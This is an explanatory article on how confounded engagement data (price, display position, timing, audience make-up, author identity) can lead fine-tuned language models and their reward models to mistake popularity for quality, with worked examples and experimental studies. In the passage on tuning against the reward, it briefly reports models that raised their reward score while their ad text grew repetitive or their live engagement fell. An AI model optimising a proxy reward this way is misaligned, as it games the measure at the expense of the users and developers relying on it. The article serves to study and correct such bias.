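# How Engagement Data Can Amplify Bias in Fine-Tuned Language Models

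## Engagement data, fine-tuning and confounding

Engagement data are the records online services keep of how people react to texts, such as clicks, votes, replies, bookings and thumbs-up. Each recorded reaction is an engagement signal. Companies use these signals to fine-tune language models, the programs behind chat services and automatic writing tools, so that the models produce text that users respond to. But a reaction also depends on who saw the text, when they saw it and how popular its subject was, and a model can pick up these circumstances along with the qualities of good writing.

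Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, uses a hypothetical holiday-rental example to illustrate the problem. A company such as Airbnb wants a model to write listing titles that bring in reservations. Its records show that listings with "affordable" in the title do well. But cheap listings attract more reservations whatever their titles, and they also tend to be the ones with that word. A model that learns from the raw records may put "affordable" on everything, including a luxury riverside property.

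An invented example shows how strong the illusion can be. Suppose a site has 100 cheap listings and 100 expensive ones, and guests book 60 of the cheap listings and 20 of the expensive ones regardless of title. Owners put "affordable" in the titles of 80 cheap listings and 10 expensive ones. Guests then book 50 of the 90 listings with the word (48 cheap and 2 expensive), or 56%, and 30 of the 110 listings without it, or 27%. The word appears to double the booking rate although it has no effect.

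### From text prediction to fine-tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to texts. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an answer one token at a time. Let $x$ be the prompt (here, a description of the property) and $y=(y_1,\dots,y_m)$ the answer (the title). The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

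Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ is its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), $m$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $y_{<j}$ is the tokens before the $j$-th. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large collection of text. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), Meta pre-trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller dataset suited to a particular purpose.

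The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}$ is the set of examples and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over them. The loss falls as the model gives the example answers a higher probability. As Zeng and colleagues explain, minimising it amounts to bringing the model's spread of answers as close as possible to the spread in the source of the examples. The method therefore imitates frequencies as well as style.

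On the invented rental site, selecting training examples by bookings would build the effect of price into them, even before any reward is used. Of all titles on the site, 45% contain "affordable". If a company trained only on the titles of booked listings, hoping to imitate success, 50 of its 80 examples, or 62.5%, would contain the word.

### Turning reactions into a reward

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model good answers but not which of two answers is better. For that, developers use a reward model, which predicts what text people will prefer or engage with. Its score then guides the tuning. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality developers want. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also treats reward models as proxy objectives.

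The usual reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the prompt $x$. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives each answer a score $r_\phi(x,y)$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts $\phi$ to minimise

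$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(\Delta_i),\qquad \Delta_i=r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons in the dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$, $y_w$ is the winning answer in each comparison and $y_l$ the losing one, the index $i$ marks the $i$-th comparison, and $\Delta_i$ is the winner's lead in score.

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged, as Lambert notes. If the rental company compares two titles for the same listing at the same price, the price contributes equally to both scores and cancels out. But if it compares a title from a cheap listing with one from an expensive listing, the price does not cancel out, and training can assign its effect to words associated with that price difference.

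In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) at Meta limited confounding by comparing versions of an ad that differed only in the body text advertisers had written. Everything else, including the image and targeting criteria, stayed the same. They kept only versions with at least 2,000 views and formed about 7 million pairs, counting the version with the higher click rate as the winner. The resulting reward model ranked about 57% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Either wording explains only a modest part of the difference in clicks, or the model captured only part of wording's effect.

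Many engagement signals record a user's reaction, if any, to a single answer rather than a choice between two. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained classifiers to predict single events, such as whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These two predictions helped to select training examples, but the main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers, because the user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

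Engagement data is noisy partly because missing feedback is ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copy, a like or a share as happening only when the user both has a positive preference for the text and acts on it. A missing like may therefore mean that the answer was poor, or that the reader was satisfied but didn't press the button.

### Tuning the model against the reward

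Reinforcement learning puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts $\theta$ so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

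The first term is the average score of the model's answers to prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model before reward-based tuning, typically after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over answers from the tuned model, of the logarithm of the tuned model's probability divided by the reference model's, and it is zero when the two models agree. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the reward change the model more.

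Developers need a penalty like this because the reward is only a proxy. Jiang and colleagues found that training reliably raised the reward score, but the ad text became irrelevant or repetitive after a certain number of steps. Nie and colleagues saw a similar failure in their twelfth version, whose win rate under the reward model for user traffic rose above 70% while its engagement in the live test got worse. However, the penalty applies whether the reward is sound or mistaken, so it restrains movement towards better titles as well as movement towards "affordable".

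Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It exploits a known formula for the best tuned model, which allows developers to replace each score with a ratio of probabilities. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

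The symbols have the same meanings as before. Each fraction is an answer's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model, and training raises this ratio for winners relative to losers. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, with β times the logarithm of the ratio in place of the score. If winners won because of price or timing, training puts that error directly into the model that writes the answers, and engineers have no separate reward model to inspect first.

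### Observational data and confounders

The rental company's records are observational data, collected from ordinary use, where nobody assigned titles to listings at random. In a randomised experiment, also called an A/B test, chance decides who gets which text or which model. Tuning on logs is attractive because, as Loghmani observes, such experiments are expensive and often infeasible, while companies already own large historical logs.

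The danger is confounding. A confounder influences both which text appears and how much engagement it gets, so the two can correlate even if the text doesn't cause the engagement. In this example, a causal diagram would have three points, labeled price, title and bookings. An arrow runs from price to title because the price of a place affects the words its owner chooses. Another runs from price to bookings because guests prefer cheap places. The company wants to measure the effect of title on bookings, which is a third arrow, but the correlation in its records mixes that effect with the effect of price.

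Random assignment stops price from influencing the title. If a coin toss decided which listings got the word "affordable", the word would appear equally often in cheap and expensive listings. On the invented site, guests would then book about 40% of the listings with the word and about 40% of those without it, so the word would no longer appear to affect bookings.

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) distinguishes between two average responses to a text $x$ (here $x$ is the text, not the prompt). Let $Y(x)$ be the response a person would give to $x$, whether or not they read it. Logs provide $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$, the average response among people who did read $x$. A company wants $\mathbb{E}[Y(x)]$, the average response if everyone in the population received it. The two averages differ when readers choose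 their own texts. In the paper's example, people who use hate speech are more likely both to engage with hateful content and to rate it positively, so its average rating is higher than it would be if everyone rated it.

Random assignment removes confounding from outside the text, but it does not separate the effects of features within the text. If titles with "affordable" also happen to be shorter, an experiment on whole titles will show which title gets more engagement, but not which property caused the difference.

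Chatbot conversations are confounded too, since users often write the prompts whose answers they judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who are more likely to ask about niche topics, which leads to answers full of jargon. They are also more inclined to like such answers, so expertise influences both the text and the reward. A reward model without information about the raters could score jargon highly for lay readers too.

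Engagement data can still be useful. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on historical clicks, then randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers either to that model or to one that only imitated selected ads. Over ten weeks, advertisers with the click-trained model had click rates 6.7% higher. The matched pairs used in training had removed the differences between ads that mislead the rental company, although the match was probably imperfect because Meta's delivery system favours versions that perform well and may have shown them to different people. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can learn something real about wording from clicks. Because it measured average click rates, it doesn't show how the gain was spread across readers.

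### Structural bias, replication and amplification

A structural bias is a lasting disadvantage to a group or topic that comes from how a platform or society is arranged. It can act as a confounder when the arrangement also affects engagement, though many confounders harm no particular group. For example, if a platform regularly shows posts in one dialect to fewer people, those posts get fewer votes regardless of their quality, and the dialect becomes a marker of low reward. A text's popularity effect is the part of its engagement that comes from the standing or exposure of its topic, author or group.

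Loghmani warns that unaddressed confounding may lead models to "replicate or amplify structural biases". The paper does not define these terms or test the proposed correction on disparities between groups. A tuned model replicates a bias if its skew is as large as the one in its training data, and amplifies it if its skew is larger than a stated baseline, usually the training data. Comparing the tuned model with the untuned one cannot establish either, because it shows only that the model learned the skew.

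An experiment in the same paper, which involved a greeting rather than a group of people, shows that the choice of baseline can determine whether a skew counts as amplified. Loghmani took answers from a question-and-answer site where posts from Mondays tend to get higher scores, and added "Happy Monday!" to the answers written on that day, about one in seven. After supervised fine-tuning, 13.7% of the model's own answers contained the word "Happy", close to the share in the data. After DPO, 21.2% did, well above that share. The proportion containing "Monday" rose from 9.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 11.8% after DPO, so DPO amplified that word relative to the earlier model but not relative to the data.

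Engagement data amplifies a structural bias over time only if four conditions hold. First, the engagement record has to favour some groups or topics for reasons other than quality. Second, the reward has to count this advantage as quality. Third, tuning has to make the model's preference stronger than the skew in the data. Fourth, reactions to the tuned model's texts have to form a new record for the next round of training. Companies already run such rounds. Nie and colleagues took Meta's characters through 15 versions of the model, and after the public launch they trained new versions on traffic from the deployed ones. They also capped each character at 3% of the selected conversations, regardless of its popularity, to keep a few favourites from dominating the training data.

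## Why engagement records favour some groups and topics

Meta's 3% cap limited how much of the training data a popular character could fill, but it did not address why that character was popular. Quality may be one reason, but popularity may also depend on where the service displayed the character, when it appeared, how the first users reacted, who used the service and what they believed about the character's creator. Any of these other factors can bring work on one topic, or by one group of authors, more clicks and votes than equally good work on other topics or by other groups.

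### Exposure and position

Users can react only to what they see. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, by Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026), expresses this as

$$C=E\cdot R$$

where $C$ is 1 if the user clicks on an item, $E$ is 1 if the user sees it, and $R$ is 1 if it is relevant to that user. A missing click therefore has two possible causes. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring*, call them "not exposed" and "not of interest". If a user sees ten films and clicks on one, the log contains nothing about the user's interest in any other film, and a model that learns only from the click will wrongly treat the remaining nine as unwanted. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation*, give the example of a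 jazz lover whose music service recommends only pop. The log shows no interest in jazz at all.

Dividing clicks by displays removes the simplest part of the problem, which is that some topics are displayed more often than others. Suppose a site displays texts on one topic 10,000 times and texts on another 2,000 times. If the first topic gets 500 clicks and the second gets 100, both have a click rate of 5%.

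However, users do not look at every item they are shown. Suppose 80% of users look at the first item in a list and 30% look at the fifth, and that 10% of those who look at either item click on it. The click rates per display are then 8% and 3%, although the items are equally appealing. This effect is called position bias. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a click rate that falls by more than half between the first and fifth positions for equally relevant items. Gong and colleagues add trust bias, which arises when people click on a top result because the system ranked it first. Trust gives the top item an advantage even among users who looked at both, so the calculation above, which assumes the same 10% rate for both positions, no longer holds.

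Past engagement often determines the ranking. Zhang and colleagues describe how services recommend popular items more often, which brings those items more interactions and makes them even more popular. A new log therefore contains skew created by earlier versions of the system. These three papers deal with items such as films, products and search results, so applying their findings to groups of authors is an inference. The inference is reasonable where a group's texts regularly appear lower on the page or less often.

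### Early votes that attract later votes

Many services display how many votes or downloads a text already has, and later users may take that number as a guide. Ordinary records can't show how much the number influences them, because a text with many early votes may simply be good. Two large experiments addressed this problem by controlling what people saw.

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where participants, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. They randomly assigned 20% of participants to an independent condition, which showed only the names of the bands and songs, and 10% to each of eight "worlds", which also showed how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with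 zero downloads. Because participants in the independent condition could not see one another's choices, a song's share of downloads there served as a measure of its quality.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient:

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}|m_i-m_j|}{2S\sum_{k=1}^{S}m_k}$$

$S$ is the number of songs and $m_i$ is song $i$'s share of all downloads. The coefficient is 0 if every song has the same share and approaches 1 if one song gets every download. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 7,149 and then 7,192 people, about 700 in each world. In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition. Success was also harder to predict, since a song's share differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the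 worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

In the first run, each participant saw the songs in a random order. In the second, the worlds listed songs by number of downloads, and inequality rose further. This increase does not show the effect of position alone, because the new layout also made the counts more prominent. The participants also differed, with 36% female in the first run and 74% in the second, though the researchers doubted that this had much effect. The comparison within each run is stronger, because participants were randomly assigned to see the counts or not.

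False popularity can have the same effect. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up by Salganik and Watts with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' true popularity so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested votes on written comments, which are closer to the texts used to tune language models. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments on a social news site to start with an artificial positive rating, an artificial negative rating or no change. According to MIT News, the next viewer was 32% more likely to up-vote a comment with a positive start than an untreated one. Comments with a positive start finished with scores 25% higher on average. A negative start attracted more down-votes, but up-votes from other users cancelled them out.

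An artificial vote might change the score by attracting a different kind of voter, or by changing the opinions of people who would have voted anyway. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that artificial votes attracted a different kind of voter. They did draw more votes, but they also changed the proportion of up-votes within the same subgroups of users, so opinion change explains at least a significant part of the effect.

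Herding can magnify luck without favouring any group. In the music market, different songs won in different worlds, and much of that randomness would average out across thousands of texts. Herding harms a group consistently if the group's texts get fewer early votes for reasons other than luck, such as position, the time of day or readers' opinions of the author.

Topics are more directly at risk. Muchnik and colleagues found positive herding on stories about politics, culture and society, and business, but not on economics, IT, fun or general news. If that difference is real, an early up-vote raises later scores more in some topics than in others, and anyone comparing raw scores across topics will wrongly attribute the extra votes to the texts. However, some topics may have had too few comments to reveal an effect. The network scientist Duncan Watts, a co-author of the music experiment,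 also questioned whether the stronger effect of positive votes was specific to the site Muchnik and colleagues studied.

### Timing

A text's age and hour of publication affect its audience. Older posts have had longer to collect votes, and posts published at busy hours get their first votes sooner. Huang and colleagues note that an item's chance of being shown also changes with new releases, promotions and trends. Click rates at the media site Upworthy varied by month, and on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, answers written on Mondays tend to score higher.

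Even a short delay can reduce engagement. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019) report in *The Dynamics of Discrimination* that late answers on Mathematics Stack Exchange generally receive little attention. For an experiment there, their research assistants worked in pairs to answer new questions quickly, with one writing the answer and the other posting it. They also posted everything between 5 and 10 p.m. from Monday to Thursday, so posting times were similar for all the authors they were comparing.

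Ordinary logs don't control for when something was posted. If a site is busiest during the American evening, people who post during the Indian evening will reach fewer readers and may collect fewer early votes, even if American readers like their work just as much. Timing can also favour a topic, for example when a site publishes most of its political stories during an election, while traffic is high.

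### Audience composition

A larger audience can outvote a smaller one without anyone behaving unfairly. Imagine a site where 80% of users belong to a majority group and 20% to a minority. Majority users click on texts about topic A 6% of the time and texts about topic B 2% of the time. Minority users do the reverse. If everyone sees both topics equally often, the average click rates are

$$\text{A}: 0.8\times 6\%+0.2\times 2\%=5.2\%$$

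$$\text{B}: 0.8\times 2\%+0.2\times 6\%=2.8\%$$

Topic A appears almost twice as successful, yet each topic serves its own audience equally well. In general, if the majority makes up a share $p$ of users, and people click on their preferred topic at rate $h$ and the other topic at rate $l$, the gap between the averages is

$$(2p-1)(h-l)$$

With these numbers it is 0.6 × 4, or 2.4 percentage points. It is zero when the groups are the same size and grows as the majority grows.

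Better writing can overcome the gap, but the standard is much higher for texts about B. To match the 5.2% average for A without gaining any majority readers, such a text would need clicks from 18% of minority users, three times their usual rate.

### Reactions to the author's identity

Readers usually see the author's name beside a text, and sometimes a reputation score. Researchers test whether this information changes readers' reactions by keeping the text the same and varying what readers know about its author.

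Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023), in *Identity effects in social media*, hid commenters' usernames from some viewers on a social news site. *New Working Paper* (Taylor, 2014), an early account of the experiment, gives 5% as the proportion of viewers who could not see a given commenter's name. The experiment lasted 89 weeks and covered nearly 350,000 comments by 3,725 people. When viewers saw names, they voted faster and gave more weight to the commenter's reputation and to whether the commenter had voted for them before.

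The original paper attributes between 28% and 61% of certain variation in voting to names. Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, reran the analysis on the same data and obtained a range of 15% to 60%. These are not percentages of all votes. Each is the extra effect of a characteristic when the name is visible, divided by the sum of that extra effect and the effect when the name is hidden. In the case of reputation and up-votes, the reanalysis gives

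$$\frac{0.159}{0.159+0.454}\approx 26\%$$

Names account for about a quarter of the link between an author's reputation and up-votes, and 60% of the link with down-votes. The rest of the up-vote link remains when names are hidden, perhaps because authors with a high reputation write better comments. The 15% figure shouldn't be used as a lower limit, because it concerns the link between reputation and replies, and Chand and colleagues found no statistically significant change in that link when names were visible. The experiment shows that readers react to known authors, but it did not compare authors by gender or race.

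Bohren and colleagues tested the effect of gender by writing 280 original questions for Mathematics Stack Exchange and assigning them at random to accounts with male or female usernames. Half the accounts were new, and research assistants had built up the other half to at least 100 reputation points, which put them in the top quarter of the site. The researchers then randomly reassigned the names on the high-reputation accounts, so that reputation reflected the same past work under female usernames as under male ones. They also posted answers to other users' questions from separate new accounts. The assistants who wrote those answers did not know whether the username would be male or female.

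The table gives the average number of up-votes minus down-votes after seven days.

| Type of post | Female username | Male username |
|---|---:|---:|
| Question from a new account | 0.88 | 1.46 |
| Question from a high-reputation account | 1.38 | 0.76 |
| Answer from a new account | 0.79 | 0.48 |

Both gaps for questions are statistically significant, but the gap for answers is not. The estimates are imprecise, with a standard error of 0.27 on the 0.58-vote gap for new accounts. However, Bohren and Imas (2015), in *Mitigating Gender Bias*, had registered their plan to test whether bias depended on reputation, so the reversal is less likely to be a chance pattern that they noticed afterwards.

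Herding could have turned a single early vote into a larger gap. To check this, the researchers counted questions with at least one up-vote. Among new accounts, 56% of questions under female names had one, compared with 73% under male names. Among high-reputation accounts, the figures were 65% under female names and 42% under male names. The asker's apparent gender therefore affected whether a question got any up-votes, and later herding could widen that systematic difference.

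Bohren and colleagues attribute the pattern to mistaken beliefs about women's ability. Voters judge a question partly by whether it is interesting, so their assumptions about its author can influence the vote, but they can judge an answer by whether it is correct. Voters who know that women face a higher standard may also infer that a woman with a high reputation is especially able. A dislike of rewarding women would not explain why the gap reverses. The experiment measured the differences in votes directly, but this explanation for them depends on the researchers' model of how voters learn.

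The reversal does not make up for women's earlier disadvantage, because those who receive too few votes at the start may never reach the reputation at which voters favour them. A single correction for gender would also be wrong for many texts, since the same female name lowered votes on a new account and raised them on an established one.

Other experiments have tested replies to requests, which resemble engagement less closely. *Gender Discrimination against Pre-PhD Students* (Berger, Doerrenberg and colleagues, 2023) invited German-speaking economists to take a survey and randomly varied the gender of the student asking. The results were consistent with same-sex discrimination, in which people are less willing to support someone of their own sex. The effect of an author's gender on engagement may therefore depend on who is in the audience.

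Milkman, Akinola and Chugh emailed more than 6,500 professors at US universities, posing as prospective doctoral students who wanted a meeting. They randomly assigned each fictional student a name that suggested a man or a woman who was white, Black, Hispanic, Indian or Chinese. In their replies, professors discriminated against women and minorities, to degrees that varied by academic field. Answering an email is more personal and takes more effort than clicking, so the size of the effect may be different for online engagement.

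None of these experiments varied the author's language or dialect. Doing so is harder than changing the author's name because it also changes the text, so a difference in votes could reflect prejudice, unfamiliar vocabulary or an imperfect translation.

### Four sources of skew in one example

The invented site, where 80% of users belong to the majority group, helps separate four sources of skew that people often confuse. The first row of the table is the original example, and each other row changes one thing about it.

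| Source of skew | What happens on the site | Click rate for A | Click rate for B | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Averaging over unequal groups | Everyone sees both topics under the same conditions | 5.2% | 2.8% | Separate click rates for each group |
| Confounding | A appears in the evening, when everyone clicks twice as often | 10.4% | 2.8% | Random publication times |
| Selective exposure | Each group sees only its preferred topic | 6.0% | 6.0% | Showing topics to users at random |
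| Audience prejudice | Majority users click on B half as often because of its authors' names | 5.2% | 2.0% | The same texts under different names |

Averaging differs from confounding in that a randomised experiment would not remove its effect. If users saw randomly chosen topics at random times, A would still have a click rate of 5.2% and B 2.8%. These rates correctly estimate how often the average user clicks, but they do not measure how good the texts are. Random publication times would remove the confounding, because A would lose its evening advantage and its rate would fall from 10.4% to 5.2%.

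Selective exposure makes the click rates equal in this example but widens the gap in the number of clicks. Suppose the site has 1,000 users. If everyone sees one text on each topic, A gets 52 clicks and B gets 28, so A accounts for 65% of the clicked texts. If each group sees only its preferred topic, A gets 48 clicks from 800 people and B gets 12 from 200, so A accounts for 80%. A company that trains on click rates would see no difference between the topics, while one that trains on every clicked text would give A four times as many examples as B.

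In causal terms, selective exposure is also a form of confounding, because a user's group influences both what they see and whether they click. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a company needs to know when each text appeared to correct the evening effect, and who saw it to correct selective exposure.

Prejudice is the hardest cause to identify from a log. Majority users' original 2% click rate for B may reflect only a lack of interest in the topic. If their rate is 1%, the overall rate for B falls to 2.0%, but either prejudice against the authors or even weaker interest in the topic would produce that fall. Showing the topics to users at random does not separate the two explanations either, because the authors' names still appear with the texts. To separate them, the company would have to show majority users the same text under different names.

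## How a reward model mistakes popularity for quality

A reward model usually receives a text and the engagement it got, but not where on the page it appeared, when it was shown or who saw it. If one of those circumstances increased clicks, the model learns to give higher scores to whatever features of the text tend to occur with that circumstance, so its quality score partly reflects popularity.

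### The error from leaving popularity out

Loghmani writes recorded engagement as a sum of three parts. In slightly simplified form,

$$u_i=g(y_i)+h(c_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

where $u_i$ is the engagement recorded for text $y_i$, such as its click rate. The function $g$ gives the effect of the text itself, and $h$ gives the popularity effect of its circumstances $c_i$, such as the slot, the hour or the price. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. A company wants its reward model to learn $g$, but a model that predicts engagement from the text alone learns the average engagement of texts like $y$:

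$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid y]=g(y)+\mathbb{E}[h(c)\mid y]$$

The last term is the error. It raises the scores of texts that regularly appear in better circumstances. If circumstances are unrelated to wording, the term is the same for every text and doesn't change the ranking.

Suppose a prominent slot on a site adds 2 percentage points to a text's click rate. Texts that name group A get the slot 70% of the time, and other texts get it 30% of the time. Outside the slot every text has a click rate of 3%, and readers don't care whether a text names the group. The average click rates are

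$$\text{names A}: 3\%+0.7\times 2\%=4.4\%$$

$$\text{does not name A}: 3\%+0.3\times 2\%=3.6\%$$

A reward model that sees only the texts credits the name with 0.8 points it did not earn.

To get the general formula, let $a_i$ be 1 if text $i$ names the group and 0 if it does not, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the text has the prominent slot. Engagement is then

$$u_i=\alpha+\tau a_i+\gamma s_i+\varepsilon_i$$

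where $\alpha$ is the starting click rate, $\tau$ is the true effect of the name and $\gamma$ is the effect of the slot. Taking the average for texts with the name and subtracting the average for texts without it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid a=1]-\mathbb{E}[u\mid a=0]=\tau+\gamma\big[P(s=1\mid a=1)-P(s=1\mid a=0)\big]$$

In the example, this is 0 + 2 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.8 points. Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. For a feature that varies by degree, such as text length, the term in square brackets becomes the covariance of the feature and the slot divided by the feature's variance.

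The error equals the slot's effect on clicks multiplied by the difference in how often the two kinds of text get the slot, so it disappears if either is zero. It can also reverse a true effect. If naming group A put some readers off and lowered clicks by 0.5 points, the log would still show a gain of 0.3 points.

Collecting more data does not help. With 10,000 displays of each kind of text, the standard error of the difference in click rates is about 0.28 points, so the 0.8-point gap is already unlikely to be due to chance. With a million displays of each, the standard error falls to about 0.03 points, but the estimate stays near 0.8 when the right answer is zero. Deleting the group's name from the texts may not help much either, because place names, topics or dialect can carry the same information.

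Researchers who build search and recommendation systems have long dealt with the same error. According to *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025), a model fitted naively to raw clicks favours items that the previous system ranked highly. Zhang and colleagues expect a language model trained on such logs to reproduce the earlier system's placements rather than users' preferences.

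Adding the popularity effect to the text effect is itself an assumption. The usual formula for clicks on ranked items instead multiplies the chance that a user sees an item by the chance that the user finds it relevant, because a click requires both. In the earlier example, 80% of users looked at the first item in a list and 30% looked at the fifth, so moving from fifth to first raised the click rate of an item that appealed to 10% of viewers from 3% to 8%, a gain of 5 points. For an item that appeals to only 2%, the same move would raise the rate from 0.6% to 1.6%, a gain of 1 point. Subtracting a flat 2 points for position would be wrong for both items.

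*Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) simulates clicks with a third formula, in which position and relevance add up inside the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$P(\text{click})=\sigma(\text{relevance score}-\ln k)$$

Under this formula, moving an item from first place to rank $k$ in the list divides its odds of a click by $k$. An item with a 50% chance of a click in first place has odds of 1 to 5 in fifth place, or about 17%. A reward model that ignores position makes the same kind of mistake under all three formulas, but the size of the mistake differs, so a company would need to know which formula fits its site before correcting it.

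### Comparing two texts for the same prompt

Reward models usually learn from pairs of texts, and pairing removes some of the error. Subtracting the outcome equation for one text from the equation for another gives

$$u_1-u_2=\big[g(y_1)-g(y_2)\big]+\big[h(c_1)-h(c_2)\big]+(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)$$

The popularity effect cancels out if both texts had the same circumstances, but texts that answer the same prompt can still have different ones. For example, two titles for the same rental property share a price, but one may have run in August and the other in February.

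In the slot example, suppose the site has two texts for each prompt, one that names group A and one that does not. Each text is displayed 2,000 times and gets the slot independently with the probabilities above. The text with the higher click rate wins. In pairs where only one text had the slot, its 2-point advantage over 2,000 displays is nearly always enough to make it win.

| Slots | Share of pairs | Pairs won by the text naming A |
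|---|---:|---:|
| Only the text naming A is prominent | 49% | about 100% |
| Both prominent or both ordinary | 42% | 50% |
| Only the other text is prominent | 9% | about 0% |
| All pairs | 100% | about 70% |

The text naming the group wins about 70% of the pairs, although the name has no effect on readers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% win rate corresponds to a reward lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. If the company kept only the pairs in which both texts had the same kind of slot, the win rate would be 50% and the lead would be zero.

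Loghmani's data from Academia Stack Exchange, the site in the "Happy Monday!" experiment, contain a mild case. Each training pair consisted of two answers to the same question, with the higher-scoring answer as the winner. Among pairs with exactly one answer written on a Monday, the Monday answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, a win rate of 52%. Changes in traffic are a more likely cause than better writing on Mondays, because the scores of questions follow a similar weekly pattern and move with the number of views.

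Comparing two texts in the same circumstances also preserves their order when the effects of relevance and visibility multiply. If 10% of viewers find one text relevant and 8% the other, their click rates are 8% and 6.4% in a slot that 80% of users look at. In a slot that 30% look at, the rates are 3% and 2.4%. The more relevant text leads in both slots, but its lead shrinks from 1.6 percentage points to 0.6, so chance reverses the order more often in the less visible slot.

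A harder problem arises when circumstances change how much people like a particular text. To allow for this, the outcome equation needs another term, $k(y,c)$, for the combined effect of text and circumstances. Even if two texts have identical circumstances $c$, subtraction leaves

$$k(y_1,c)-k(y_2,c)$$

Suppose a service asks the same user to compare two answers. The user's habit of pressing thumbs-up on almost everything doesn't affect the comparison, because it raises both answers' scores equally. But a taste for jargon still biases the comparison towards the answer with more of it.

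### When users' aims shape their prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, who gave the example of medical experts and jargon, take from causal inference three assumptions that preference data must satisfy for a reward model to score new prompts and answers correctly.

Consistency means that a person's recorded preference is the one they would have had if someone had assigned them those answers. On a public site, visible vote counts may violate consistency, because a reader's reaction to the same text then depends on how earlier readers voted.

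Unconfoundedness means that, after accounting for the information the model has, which texts a person judges is unrelated to how that person would judge them. A company can achieve this by randomly assigning prompts to hired raters. It fails when users write their own prompts and the interests that lead them to a topic also affect which answers they like. A related problem can arise when users choose whether to react, and *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* lists selection bias among the obstacles to learning from clicks, copies and upvotes.

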